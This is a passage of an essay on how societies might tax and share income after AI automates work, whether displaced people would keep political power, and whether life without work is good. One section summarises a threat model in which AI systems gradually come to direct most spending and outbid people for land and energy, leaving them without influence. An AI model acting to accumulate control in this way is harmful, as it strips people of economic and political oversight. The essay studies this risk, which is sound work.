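Here ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, a 10 per cent cut in the part of each pound that workers keep reduces their hours by about 5 per cent. With a labour share of 60 per cent, a tax on wages could then raise at most 46 per cent of output. With a labour share of 5 per cent, it could raise just under 5 per cent, and only at a rate of 98 per cent. American governments currently raise about 25 per cent of output.

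Korinek and Lockwood would therefore move first to taxes on consumption, such as value-added tax. Owners of capital pay these whenever they spend, and they discourage investment less than a tax on returns does. Suppose someone has £100 that will grow to £110 in a year. With a 25 per cent consumption tax, they can buy £80 of goods now or £88 next year, so waiting still earns 10 per cent. With a 25 per cent tax on investment returns, they can buy £100 of goods now or £107.50 next year, so waiting earns only 7.5 per cent.

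A consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5 per cent to raise all of America's present government revenue. A country without wages might need a much higher rate, and could in principle set one because there would be no work left to discourage. Smuggling, fraud and people making things at home to avoid the tax would limit how high the rate could go.

A consumption tax raises little from owners who consume little. An owner who spends £10 million a year on consumption and invests £10 billion in new data centres pays the tax on about a thousandth of the total. If AI companies reinvested nearly everything they made, or AI systems ended up controlling the capital themselves, the state would have to tax the capital directly.

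Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AI capital to harvesting a tree that is still growing. Suppose £100 billion of AI capital grows to £120 billion in a year. A 4 per cent tax on the total gives people £4.8 billion and leaves £115.2 billion to keep growing. An 11 per cent tax gives them £13.2 billion and leaves £106.8 billion. If the capital keeps growing by 20 per cent a year before tax, the lower tax brings in more each year after about 14 years.

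The best rate depends on how patient people are. In the simplest version of the model, it equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 per cent a year. It rises to about 11 per cent if people are less willing to give up spending now for the sake of descendants who will be much richer anyway. The model assumes that a single AI entity owns everything and always pays its taxes.

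Some profits can be taxed more heavily without discouraging anyone. Economists use the word rent for income above what an owner needs to make an activity worthwhile. Land is the usual example, since nobody stops supplying it when the tax goes up. Monopoly profits also include rent. If a monopoly bakery charged £1 for a loaf that cost it 12.5p to make, it would still want to bake the loaf after paying tax on most of the difference. In practice, rents are hard to distinguish from the rewards of risky investments that succeeded.

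Many proposals would tax AI specifically. Korinek and Lockwood point out that a yearly tax on the bakery's machine would discourage the bakery from buying one, while a tax on a household's robot cleaning service is just another consumption tax. They would start by taxing services that households buy and leave taxes on robots and computing hardware mainly for later. Growiec and colleagues think a tax on tokens, the units of text that language models process, could reduce inequality for a while, but would raise less and less revenue as software's share of income fell.

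### Capital that can leave

Capital is harder to tax if it can move abroad. A data centre can't move once it's built, but its owner can build the next one in another country. Companies can also move profits on paper, for instance by having a subsidiary in a low-tax country own their patents and charge the rest of the group for using them. Growiec and colleagues think that without international cooperation, tax havens would let large technology companies avoid most of a capital tax.

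Countries have cooperated only partly on taxing multinationals so far. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits wherever they book them. The United States never wrote the agreement into law, and in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from its main rules. Those groups include most of the biggest AI companies.

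A government can do better by taxing things that stay in the country. Customers pay value-added tax where they live, wherever the seller is. Growiec and colleagues also discuss a proposal to base large companies' contributions on their sales in each country, so that a company could escape a country's charge only by giving up its customers there.

This still leaves poor countries badly placed, because most of the owners would live abroad. Growiec and colleagues note that inequality within such a country is the same whether the income goes to foreigners or to autonomous AI systems.

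### Four ways of sharing the money

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts the main proposals by how much control they give people over the machines that produce the income.

| | Who pays | Who owns the capital | What people receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Taxpayers, who would mostly be owners of capital | Private owners, as now | Regular cash |
| Universal basic services | The same taxpayers, or a state fund | Mostly private owners | Free health care, schooling, housing and food |
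| Sovereign wealth fund | Taxpayers, companies that hand over shares, or buyers of the country's oil | The state | Dividends or public services |
| Universal basic capital | Taxpayers, or companies that hand over shares | Each citizen | Shares and the dividends on them |

Basic income is the simplest option. Paying everyone the same amount does not by itself narrow the gaps between their incomes, so its effect on inequality depends mostly on who pays the tax. The payment also has to keep up with the economy. Iran began paying almost every citizen 455,000 rials a month in 2010, after it cut fuel subsidies. At first the payments came to more than a quarter of the typical household's income, but the government left the amount unchanged for years and inflation wiped out most of its value.

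Giving every American adult even $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of GDP. Some of that money might end up with landlords, because rents would rise with the payments if people wanted to live in the same few places and nobody built more homes there.

Free services protect people from that kind of price rise. Rising rents don't affect a tenant in free public housing, and a state that runs clinics can pass on the savings from cheaper AI doctors. Trammell and Ho describe basic services as a Nordic welfare state that also provides food and housing. But officials decide what people get, and someone who dislikes the free flat has no money to rent another. The taxes that fund these services are also no easier to collect than those that fund cash payments.

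### What the cash trial found

The largest American test of unconditional cash came from OpenResearch, a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's Sam Altman, who gave $14 million of his own money. From 2020 to 2023 it paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois, and $50 a month to a comparison group of 2,000. Participants were aged 21 to 40 when the trial began. Their average household income was about $30,000, so the larger payment raised it by about 40 per cent.

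In results published in 2024, people who received $1,000 a month were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group and worked about 1.3 hours a week less. Their yearly income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 lower. They spent about $310 more a month, mostly on food, rent and transport. They were less stressed and less short of food in the first year, but these gains faded, and their physical health did not measurably improve.

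This is good evidence against the fear that people would stop working if given money, but it is little evidence about an economy without wages. Under full automation, nobody would need people to work, so it would not matter whether cash discouraged them from working. People in the trial added the payments to their wages, whereas people without wages would have to live on them, and $12,000 a year is below the American poverty line for a single adult.

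The trial was also funded from outside, so other people in Texas and Illinois did not pay higher taxes for it. Its 1,000 recipients were too few to affect local rents or prices. A permanent national scheme would raise taxes and affect rents or prices, and its recipients could plan their lives around it. The trial's participants knew that their payments would stop after three years, which gave them a good reason to keep their jobs.

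### Alaska and Norway

Alaska shares income from capital with its residents. It has put part of its oil revenue into the Alaska Permanent Fund since the 1970s, and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. The fund is worth over $80 billion, or more than $100,000 per resident.

Alaska's Permanent Fund paid its first dividend, of $1,000, in 1982. The 2025 dividend was also $1,000, which by then bought less than a third as much. It had been much higher in between, and the formula in state law would have paid about $3,800 in 2025. But in 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor cut the dividend by half, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that legislators could decide the amount each year like any other spending. The dividend now competes with schools and roads, which take most of the money the state draws from the fund. Residents do not own shares in the fund,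 so they could stop this only by voting.

Norway invests its oil money abroad and uses it to help fund public services instead of paying citizens a dividend. Its Government Pension Fund Global is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund and was worth about 21 trillion kroner (roughly $2.1 trillion) at the end of 2025, or nearly 4 million kroner for each Norwegian. Governments aim to spend no more than about 3 per cent of the fund a year, the return they expect after inflation. This spending covers around a quarter of the national budget.

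Three per cent of Norway's fund comes to about $11,000 a year for each person in the country. Norwegians still need jobs, and still pay high taxes on their wages and spending. Building the fund to this size took thirty years and a great deal of oil. The fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, on behalf of less than 0.1 per cent of the world's people.

Other countries could not all do the same at today's values. The world's listed shares are worth something like $130 trillion, or about $16,000 per person, and 3 per cent of that each year would be under $500. Public ownership could replace wages only if capital became far more valuable, as it probably would under full automation.

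A fund like this also partly avoids the problem of capital flight. Trammell and Ho point out that a shareholder receives dividends wherever a company moves, whereas a government can lose tax revenue when a company leaves. Korinek and Lockwood also see public shareholdings as insurance. If the labour share collapses, a state that depends on wage taxes loses revenue, but its shares would do well. If AI disappoints, the state still has wage taxes and shares with ordinary returns. But a state without oil has to tax, borrow or take shares from companies to build up a fund, and if investors already expect AI to be hugely profitable, the shares will be expensive.

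### Giving people the shares

Universal basic capital would put the shares in citizens' names, which would make it harder for a legislature to spend the dividends on something else. The danger is that citizens would sell their shares. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply for cash, and control of the most valuable companies soon passed to managers and a few financiers.

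Growiec and colleagues think people should not be able to sell or accumulate their basic capital, because otherwise it would do little about inequality. A share that nobody can sell works much like a basic income that rises automatically with the value of capital. In their model, a tax on capital that pays for a basic income can produce the same incomes as basic capital. They expect the tax to work worse in practice, because private owners would still have reasons to hide their wealth, move it abroad, and lobby for the basic income to grow more slowly than profits.

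Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons why the state should not just pay cash and let people buy shares if they want them. People used to living on wages might save too little. Wealth in a few hands might give its owners power over everybody else, harming people who had no part in buying or selling the shares. And a large public fund could invest in private companies that don't accept small investors.

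### The case for common ownership

Socialists would go further and bring the machines into common ownership. The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* (2026) gives one reason this is urgent: AI will make it even harder for workers to organise, and more necessary. Marx's worry about who owns the product also applies. If a few people owned the robots and the state taxed them, everyone else would depend on that tax surviving every election and lobbying campaign.

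Growiec and colleagues show how close basic capital is to the other proposals. If it covered every machine and everyone had an equal share, the result would be what the writer Aaron Bastani has called "fully automated luxury communism". A 100 per cent tax on income from capital, shared equally, would in theory produce the same incomes. But private owners would still decide how to use the machines, and would have no financial reason to look after them.

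The usual objection to common ownership is that people work less hard if they don't keep what they earn. Full automation would make that objection irrelevant, but someone would still have to decide whether to build more bakeries or more hospitals, and close the projects that failed. Politicians are often bad at both. In the 1990s, the economist John Roemer proposed a way round this problem. Every adult would receive coupons to buy shares in competing companies, and could swap these shares for others but never sell them for money. Companies would still compete for investors, and nobody could build up a fortune or leave one to their children.

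Common ownership also doesn't guarantee that ordinary people are in control. Professional managers run Norway's fund, and it never holds more than a small part of any company it invests in abroad. If a state owned all the robots and was accountable to nobody, it would be at least as dangerous as a few unaccountable billionaires owning them.

### What economists and AI companies propose

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay for Google DeepMind, evaluates eleven policies by how much power they would give people, how well they would protect living standards, whether they would work in several different futures, and how easy they would be to introduce. The last two tests are important because nobody knows how far automation will go, and a scheme that makes sense only under full automation would be a poor choice today.

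A DeepMind research paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, uses an automated system with several agents to assess 24 policies. As the foundation, it recommends a negative income tax, which pays people with low incomes instead of charging them. If the state paid £10,000 a year to people with no earnings and withdrew 40p for each pound earned, someone earning £10,000 would receive £6,000, and payments would stop once earnings reached £25,000. A negative income tax costs much less than a basic income while most people have jobs. If wages disappeared, nearly everyone would receive the full amount, and the tax would become a basic income without a new law.

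More elaborate schemes need information that may not exist. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a levy on the value that AI and robots add, with a higher rate for companies that replace workers and a lower one for those that train them. The money would pay for payroll tax cuts and a public fund. Companies with large public research grants or contracts would also give the fund between 1 and 5 per cent of their shares. The paper outlines a simulation to test the scheme. To put the scheme into practice, tax officials would have to work out how much of each product's value came from people and how much from software, which companies themselves often don't know.

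The heads of AI companies have proposed different policies. Amodei names universal basic income as one way to provide the long-term support he has suggested. Altman, who helped fund the cash trial, told The Atlantic in May 2026 that fixed cash payments would not be enough by themselves, according to Knight. He now prefers public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give each person a claim on computing capacity to use or sell. A fixed amount of compute might not support anyone for long, since its price would fall as compute became plentiful. A fixed share of the world's compute would be safer.

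Gene Sperling, a former economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, thinks all of these plans have the wrong goal. In *On AI* (2026), he argues that equal payments to everyone would use up the money needed to create jobs, and that workers get raises when employers compete for them, which requires full employment. He would spend the gains from AI on new jobs in areas such as care. Representative Greg Casar has proposed something similar, a tax on AI that would pay for a mass employment programme (The American Prospect, *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, 2026).

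In a poll that Bruenig cites, 54 per cent of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating well-paid jobs, and 17 per cent preferred direct income support. Public jobs make sense while there is useful work that the market won't pay for. Under full automation, a machine could do that work too, and the wage would in effect be a basic income that people had to go to work to receive. Korinek and Lockwood cite research concluding that this would be worthwhile only if work had benefits that people overlooked when deciding whether to work, such as company or a daily routine.

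### What governments have done

Very little of this is law. Growiec and colleagues write that no country has permanently adopted a universal basic income. The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 40,000 people, may have come closest. In late 2025 it began paying its resident citizens about $200 every three months, which helps with everyday expenses but doesn't replace a wage. The money comes from a trust fund that the United States helped to set up, partly to compensate for nuclear tests.

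Governments haven't rushed to tax machines either. South Korea's 2017 measure, which newspapers called the world's first robot tax, only reduced a tax break for companies that bought automated equipment. In the United States, Brookings describes a rush of election-year proposals, "yielding a soup, not a plan". It finds the most promising examples in the states, including requirements to keep people involved in automated work and a "right to retraining". These could slow job losses or help people find new jobs, but they wouldn't provide an income to people no employer needed.

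The closest thing to universal basic capital is an American law of July 2025. The government puts $1,000 into an investment account for every American child born from 2025 to 2028, invested in funds that track the American stock market. Families and employers can add more, up to a yearly limit, so children with richer parents will probably end up with much larger accounts. If the shares grew by 6 per cent a year after inflation, the government's $1,000 would be worth about $2,850 when the child turned 18. Withdrawing 3 per cent a year, the share of its national fund that Norway allows itself to spend, would provide about $85 a year.

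## Would people whose work is not needed keep their political power?

Every way of replacing wages, from a basic income to a national fund, depends on governments to maintain it. When Alaska's governor halved the annual dividend from the state's oil fund in 2016, residents could do little about it except vote. Under full automation, voting might be the only power most people had left, because their strikes would no longer disrupt production.

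Some writers on AI doubt that the vote alone would give much power to people whose work is not needed. In 1800 hardly anyone could vote, and governments spent very little on ordinary people's schooling or health. Over the next century and a half, employers came to need workers who could read, and governments came to need ordinary people as taxpayers and soldiers. Workers could also stop production by striking. On this view, they won votes, schools and pensions largely because states and employers couldn't do without them. By the same reasoning, AI that ran production and management might end owners' disputes with staff, but it would also remove their main reason to make concessions.

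### The comparison with oil states

Rudolf Laine argued in a 2024 essay that AI would remove much of the pressure on powerful countries to grant democracy and share wealth. As Scott Alexander summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, these countries have needed an educated and fairly free workforce, and people who were that useful could demand democracy and then a share of the wealth. Laine's best case is "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", where everyone lives well but people without capital can't change much.

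Laine and Luke Drago extended the argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that governments and companies look after people because people bring in money and because they can threaten their rulers' hold on power by voting or revolting. Technology companies offered engineers free meals and laundry because the engineers could otherwise have gone to a rival. If AI earned the money, the first reason would disappear.

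Their main evidence comes from rentier states, countries that live largely on income from a natural resource such as oil. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler throughout. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

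The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, explain such differences by what rulers fear. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion, so he had good reason to buy support. A ruler who doesn't need his people's money may therefore still spend money on them if he fears them. Drago and Laine think AI would weaken this incentive too, because software could detect a revolt early and drones could put it down.

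The resource curse, a term Richard Auty coined in 1993, is the idea that resource wealth makes countries worse off in the long run. Paul Krugman calls it "familiar though controversial". One difficulty is that bad government can drive away every industry except oil, which makes it look as if oil ruined the country.

Norway is the best-known exception. It had a stable democracy, working courts and little corruption before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. That is encouraging for today's rich democracies, which would go into full automation with their institutions already in place.

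But Norway has always needed its people to work. Oil provides about 30 per cent of the state's revenue, compared with 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and much of the rest comes from taxes on Norwegians' wages and spending. Norway has shown that a democracy can cope with a great deal of oil, but no country has yet tested whether one can cope with not needing its citizens' work at all.

### How workers got the vote

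*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that rich people in the nineteenth century gave poor people the vote because they feared revolution and the vote was the only promise the poor would believe. The rich did so even though they expected to pay higher taxes as a result.

Suppose a revolution would make each poor person £50 a year better off. The rich could try to prevent it by paying each of them £100 in any year when revolution threatened. But if revolution threatened only one year in ten, the payments would average £10 a year, and the poor would do better to revolt when they could. Giving them the vote would prevent the revolution, because they could then set taxes themselves every year. If revolution threatened nine years in ten, the payments would average £90 a year, and the rich could avoid a revolution without sharing power.

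Acemoglu and Robinson think this is why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced workers' insurance before full democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. But Germany is an awkward example, because most German men could already vote when the insurance began and the insurance redistributed very little, as Adam Przeworski notes in *Conquered or Granted?* (2009).

Britain fits this account better. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 voting reform, told Parliament "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". The 1867 reform followed riots in Hyde Park and gave working-class voters a majority in the towns. Taxes then rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds at school rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900.

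Governments rarely admit how much they fear revolution, so *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) uses revolutions in neighbouring countries as a measure of the threat. Across Europe between 1820 and 1938, one more revolutionary event nearby was associated with a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75 per cent higher odds of a major reform. These estimates control for income, education, war and other influences. Omitted factors would need to be at least 2.5 times as important as the included ones to explain away the result.

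Przeworski's worldwide data suggest that poor men won the vote by fighting for it, and that women mostly got it later, when the parties those men supported saw women's votes as a way to win elections. Teele's *Women & the Vote* (2020) also finds that in the largest group of countries, where women's suffrage came gradually, politicians supported it when they expected women to vote for them. People who pose little threat to a government can therefore gain political rights, provided parties are already competing for votes.

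This history supports only part of the argument. Governments seem to have given way mainly out of fear, and workers can be frightening even when nobody wants to hire them. Acemoglu and Robinson list among the unrest before 1832 the Luddites and the Swing Riots of 1830, in which farm labourers smashed threshing machines that were taking their winter work. People displaced by machines helped to bring about reform, although mainly the middle classes got the vote in 1832.

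Full automation would therefore threaten democracy most if it extended to the police and the army. Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that nobody can take the vote away again, because they argue that people are difficult to exclude once they have formed parties. But France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and had a coup the following year. If machines did the policing, excluding people could become much easier.

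### Soldiers and taxes on the rich

Armies also matter to whether governments would tax the owners of machines. Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, found that over the past century, large increases in taxes on the rich relative to everyone else were associated with mass mobilisation for war. When ordinary men had to fight, people demanded that the rich pay their share. Without a war, neither universal suffrage nor left-wing government consistently had this effect. Their *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012) reports the same pattern in two centuries of inheritance tax.

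Soldiers seem to have mattered less for the vote itself. Przeworski found that the size of the army made no difference, though Aidt and Jensen found some evidence that wars prompted reform.

These results give reason to doubt that voters would simply tax the owners of AI. Democracies have built large welfare states with broad taxes on wages and spending, without taxing the rich very heavily. Under full automation, the money would have to come from the rich. The wars that persuaded past governments to tax them relied on conscripts, whom an army of drones would not need.

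### Losing influence without a coup

People could lose control of the economy even if nobody set out to take it from them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of America's GDP and pay for work about 60 per cent. Most of the economy is people making things for other people, so it broadly produces what people want without anyone planning it. People also influence it on purpose when they strike, boycott a company or refuse to work for an industry they think harmful. An industry that nobody wanted to work for could use AI instead.

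In their account, people lose this influence through ordinary competition. A firm that lets AI make its investment decisions does better than one that waits for a human to check them, so other firms follow. People expect machines to take over certain jobs and stop training for them, which makes firms even more dependent on AI. Eventually AI systems direct most spending, much of it towards things such as data centres that only other AI systems use.

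Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In the milder one, people have more money than they do now, from shares or state payments, but less and less say in what the economy does. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. This resembles what Barnett fears will happen to wages, except that even people with some income could be priced out.

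Redistribution would help people who lost their wages, but it could weaken their political power. Governments now depend on taxes from citizens. If they instead taxed AI companies and gave the money to citizens, citizens would depend on the government, which could threaten to stop the payments. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that using the state to fix the economy would make it much more important to keep the state under control.

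*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI would keep improving without interruption while people lost influence. That doubt is reasonable, since unrest or a slump could cut off the money that AI development needs. But progress could resume afterwards, so an interruption might only delay people's loss of influence.

### Why support might last anyway

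Trammell and Ho think this pessimism may go too far. Almost every rich country already makes large payments to people whose work it doesn't need, mainly the elderly, but also disabled and destitute people. They see no law of nature that would stop these payments from continuing indefinitely.

They also explain how rich people could keep paying tax even if no one could frighten them into it. When one rich person evades tax today, the others in effect help to punish the evader, because their taxes fund the courts and inspectors. Each pays partly because the others would help to punish anyone who didn't. An arrangement like this can last a long time, but a shock could upset it, or the rich could agree to change it.

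I find the example of the elderly less comforting than it sounds. Nearly every worker expects to grow old, and anyone could become disabled, so people who pay for pensions and disability benefits are partly insuring themselves and their parents. The owners of a fully automated economy wouldn't expect to end up living on a basic income. But benefits can outlast the power that won them. About a third of American workers belonged to a union in the 1950s and only about a tenth do now, yet public spending on pensions and health care for the old has grown greatly. Old people vote, and politicians who try to cut their benefits tend to lose support.

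Adam Smith remarked that we get our dinner from the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker. The essay *The benevolence of the butcher* argues that a basic income would rely on benevolence instead, since "you can't withdraw labour no one wants". One commenter replied that states collect taxes by force and that voters control the state. The rich depend on the state too, the commenter added, because almost everything they own is a legal title that the police and courts have to enforce. The commenter also doubted that labour's 60 per cent share of income is what sustains American democracy.

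Other readers answered that overthrowing a government currently takes many people, any of whom might refuse or tell the authorities, while someone who controlled an army of robots would need almost no help. Alexander thinks having several companies and governments with powerful AI would offer some protection, because none could easily overthrow the rest and ordinary democratic politics would continue. He thinks voters might then tax great fortunes far more heavily than now, since growth would no longer depend on letting people build them.

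Drago and Laine accept that laws and customs have inertia, but they expect incentives to outweigh it in the long run because countries compete. In their example from ancient warfare, bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield and everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power spread out again. A country that spent its AI wealth on its people might similarly lose out to one that spent everything on more AI.

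How much a country would lose by supporting people whose work is not needed depends on growth. Suppose it costs half of today's GDP to give everyone a decent life. If the economy grew a hundredfold and prices stayed the same, that would cost half a per cent of GDP, and a ruthless rival would gain very little by abandoning its people. Competition between countries would be far more dangerous if growth were modest, or if land and energy became so expensive that the cost of supporting people rose along with output.

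### Machines that citizens could switch off

Trammell and Ho also consider giving people something like the power to strike. In their thought experiment, the state gives each citizen valuable equipment with a device that lets them redirect it, shut it down or destroy it. If the government stopped paying people or cancelled an election, citizens could shut down part of the economy, as striking workers do.

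They admit that the idea sounds cartoonish and that such switches would bring immense risks. A criminal or a hostile country could get hold of them, and one angry owner might wreck something a hospital relied on. *The benevolence of the butcher* suggests a similar scheme in which each citizen holds part of a cryptographic key that every order to the AI requires. Ideally, it would take thousands or millions of citizens acting together to freeze the country.

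Cryptographers can already do this on a small scale. They can split a key among 100 people so that any 60 of them can use it, which means that any 41 can block its use by refusing. Extending this to millions of people would be hard, but the bigger problem is probably that an owner could secretly build new machines without the lock. To prevent that, somebody would have to inspect every factory, and the inspectors would need the same kind of power that the scheme is supposed to secure.

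### The transition paradox

The philosopher Aksel Sterri, in *AI and the Transition Paradox*, a post on Oxford University's practical ethics blog, thinks a basic income funded by taxes on capital and property would be a reasonable replacement for wages. He sees the transition as the harder problem, because the more workers AI replaces, the less power they have to win the institutions they would need without work.

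The paradox depends on how countries got their welfare states. Steven Pinker has argued that countries spend more on schools, health care and social insurance as they get richer, because that is what people want. Sterri thinks people had to fight for these things. In his account, they succeeded because they could stop production, because elites feared revolution, especially after Russia's in 1917, and because full employment made workers hard to replace. He adds that governments did little to tax capital and land even when unions were at their strongest.

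The link between wealth and welfare spending can't by itself show whether people would keep their political power if their work weren't needed, because most countries that got rich needed more skilled workers as they did so. Some oil states help separate the two because they grew rich without needing many workers. One of them, Equatorial Guinea, shows that a country's wealth alone doesn't guarantee its people welfare or political power.

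If Sterri is right, it would be a mistake to wait for mass unemployment before creating a new system, because the unemployed would have the strongest reason to demand one and the least power to get it. Sterri also warns that they might blame immigrants or foreign powers instead of uniting behind a basic income. Drago and Laine similarly worry that the damage could begin while people were still building the institutions meant to prevent it.

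Workers might not lose their power steadily, though. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise as long as the tasks that only people can do limit how much the economy produces. Workers who did the last few essential tasks, such as repairing power lines, could halt a largely automated economy by striking, which might give them more leverage than any union has today. But they might use it only for themselves, and young people who can't find a first job have no employer to strike against.

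Voters are unlikely to support a generous basic income while most of them have jobs. But a government could pass a law early that costs little now and expands automatically, such as a negative income tax, which pays people more as their earnings fall. If wages then disappeared, payments would increase without a new vote, and it would take a vote to stop them.

Some safeguards would be easy to adopt now. Alexander suggests asking AI companies whether their models' instructions put the company or the government first when the two conflict. He thinks a polite letter from the White House could settle the matter now, though this would protect people only if the government stayed democratic. A law that kept humans in charge of police and military units would be riskier, because the country might fall behind rivals without one. But it would preserve soldiers' ability to refuse to fire, which has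 been the most important check in past revolutions.

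## Would life without paid work be good for people?

Suppose people kept enough political power to secure a good income for everyone, with or without a job. Nobody would have to work for a living, which many people would count as pure gain. But jobs also give people things that money can't buy, and those who lose their jobs often miss these as well as the pay.

### What jobs provide besides pay

In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, Gheaus and Herzog identify four goods that work can provide besides money. Excellence means getting good at something that takes time to learn. Social contribution means doing something useful for others. Community means doing things together with people who treat one another more or less as equals, and social recognition is the respect people earn by what they do. A job can provide one without the others. A lonely gravedigger may know that her work matters,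 yet get no company, respect or sense of mastery from it.

The two philosophers think people look for these goods in jobs largely because jobs take up so much of their time. Someone who works full-time and looks after children has little time left to learn the cello or run a football club. With a basic income, people could leave their jobs and find the same goods elsewhere.

People could plausibly find excellence and community without paid work, but contributing to the good of others would probably be harder. If a machine could do every useful thing better and more cheaply, someone who cooked for a hundred strangers would be helping them less than the machine could. *Good Work* criticises Gheaus and Herzog for underrating contribution, and argues that most people want work only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. People could still help in ways that depend on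 who is helping, as when a grandfather teaches a child to bake, but it would be much harder to be useful to strangers.

### The case against work

Bertrand Russell argued in *In Praise of Idleness* (1932) that workers don't share this high opinion of work. He had never heard a worker say he was happiest when he returned to work. He thought they rightly saw work as "a necessary means to a livelihood" and got their happiness from leisure.

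Bertrand Russell's "In Praise of Idleness" gives the example of workers who make all the pins the world needs in eight hours a day. An invention then doubles what each worker can make. The sensible response would be for everyone to work four hours, but the men go on working eight, some employers go bankrupt, and half the men lose their jobs. With 100 workers, the invention would free 400 hours a day either way, but in the second case all those hours go to 50 people who can't afford to enjoy them.

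Russell wanted a four-hour working day, close to Keynes's fifteen-hour week, rather than no work at all. He thought it unjust for anyone to consume more than they produced, because somebody else would have to do the disagreeable work. Full automation would remove that objection to idleness, but not his worry that people who have worked long hours all their lives get bored if they suddenly stop. He thought education should teach people how to use their leisure.

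John Danaher (2019) argues in *Automation and Utopia* that paid work is bad for most people most of the time, including many who enjoy it. In *The Case Against Work*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, he gives three reasons: employers have too much power over their staff, outsourcing has made jobs less secure, and work occupies people's minds even at home. One American insurer paid staff a bonus if they could prove they slept at least eight hours a night.

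The evils of today's jobs would disappear along with the jobs, as supporters of the claim expect. But Deranty argues in *The case for work* (2024) that organising work badly now is not a good reason to want a society beyond work. He also told the magazine Farsight, in *Why We Shouldn't Wish Work Away*, that work binds communities together.

Danaher sees a more awkward problem for his own position, which is that machines able to take over the unpleasant jobs would probably take over science and the relief of suffering too. People would then receive good things without having done anything to bring them about. His *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) responds by recommending a life of games, along with family and friends. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Suits's idea that a game is a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A blacksmith who makes swords by hand is already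 close to playing a game, since nobody needs the swords. If he didn't have to sell them, he could make each one as well as he knew how.

Games can offer excellence, company and the respect of other players. They can't offer contribution as Danaher defines it, because a game serves no larger purpose. He argues that people may have a duty to step aside where machines do better. For example, if self-driving cars were safer, it would be wrong to insist on driving. That is a good reason to let machines take over such work, but people might still miss being useful.

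### Marienthal

In 1929 a textile factory closed in Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people. Nearly every family had depended on it. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel's *Marienthal* describes what researchers found there in the winter of 1931–32, when only about one family in five still had a member in regular work.

The villagers had more free time than before but did less. Loans from the workers' library fell by 49 per cent in two years, although it had stopped charging for them. Of 100 men, 88 wore no watch. The researchers counted from a window how often people stopped as they walked down the main street. About two thirds of the men stopped at least twice, compared with 5 of the 32 women. The researchers also asked the men to write down what they did each hour, and one man's entry for part of the morning was "In the meantime midday comes around."

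The women still had homes to run and kept their sense of time. But many wanted to go back to the factory, even though working there had meant doing housework late into the night. One said she wanted to return not only for the money but because a person stuck at home alone "isn't really alive".

*An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932) calls the villagers' free time a "delusive gift". It also reports that people left their political parties and stopped reading newspapers even when both were free. This gives reason to doubt that people without jobs would defend their incomes through politics.

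Poverty accounts for a good deal of this. Relief payments averaged about a quarter of normal wages, and the researchers found that morale closely followed income. Families they judged "unbroken" had 34 schillings a month per adult, with each child counted as a fraction of an adult, while those they called apathetic had 19. A difference of five schillings could decide whether parents had a child's shoes repaired or kept the child at home. Some activities also revived after the first shock, and the theatre club went from four productions in 1929 to ten in 1930. Marienthal therefore shows that free time is little use to people who are poor and see no future, but it can't show what they would do with a secure income.

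### Retiring from unemployment

*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) better separates the effect of losing money from the effect of losing a job. It uses a German survey that asks the same people every year to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Among 696 people who had been unemployed for at least two years, average satisfaction rose from 6.1 to 6.5 when they retired. They had no job before or after, and their household income rose by only about 6 per cent.

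The researchers think this happens because people suffer when they fall short of what society expects of their group. Society expects people of working age to have a job but doesn't expect this of pensioners, so an unemployed person who retires can stop falling short without doing anything differently. The difference between men and women fits this explanation. After the researchers allowed for changes in health, income and family life, men who retired from unemployment and had no earlier long spell of it gained about 0.4 points more than people retiring from jobs. Women in the same position gained almost nothing extra, perhaps because people expected less of them as breadwinners.

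People who were unemployed before they retired remained less satisfied than other pensioners. But those of them who had been in work three years before retiring were already less satisfied at that time, so unemployment probably didn't cause most of the gap.

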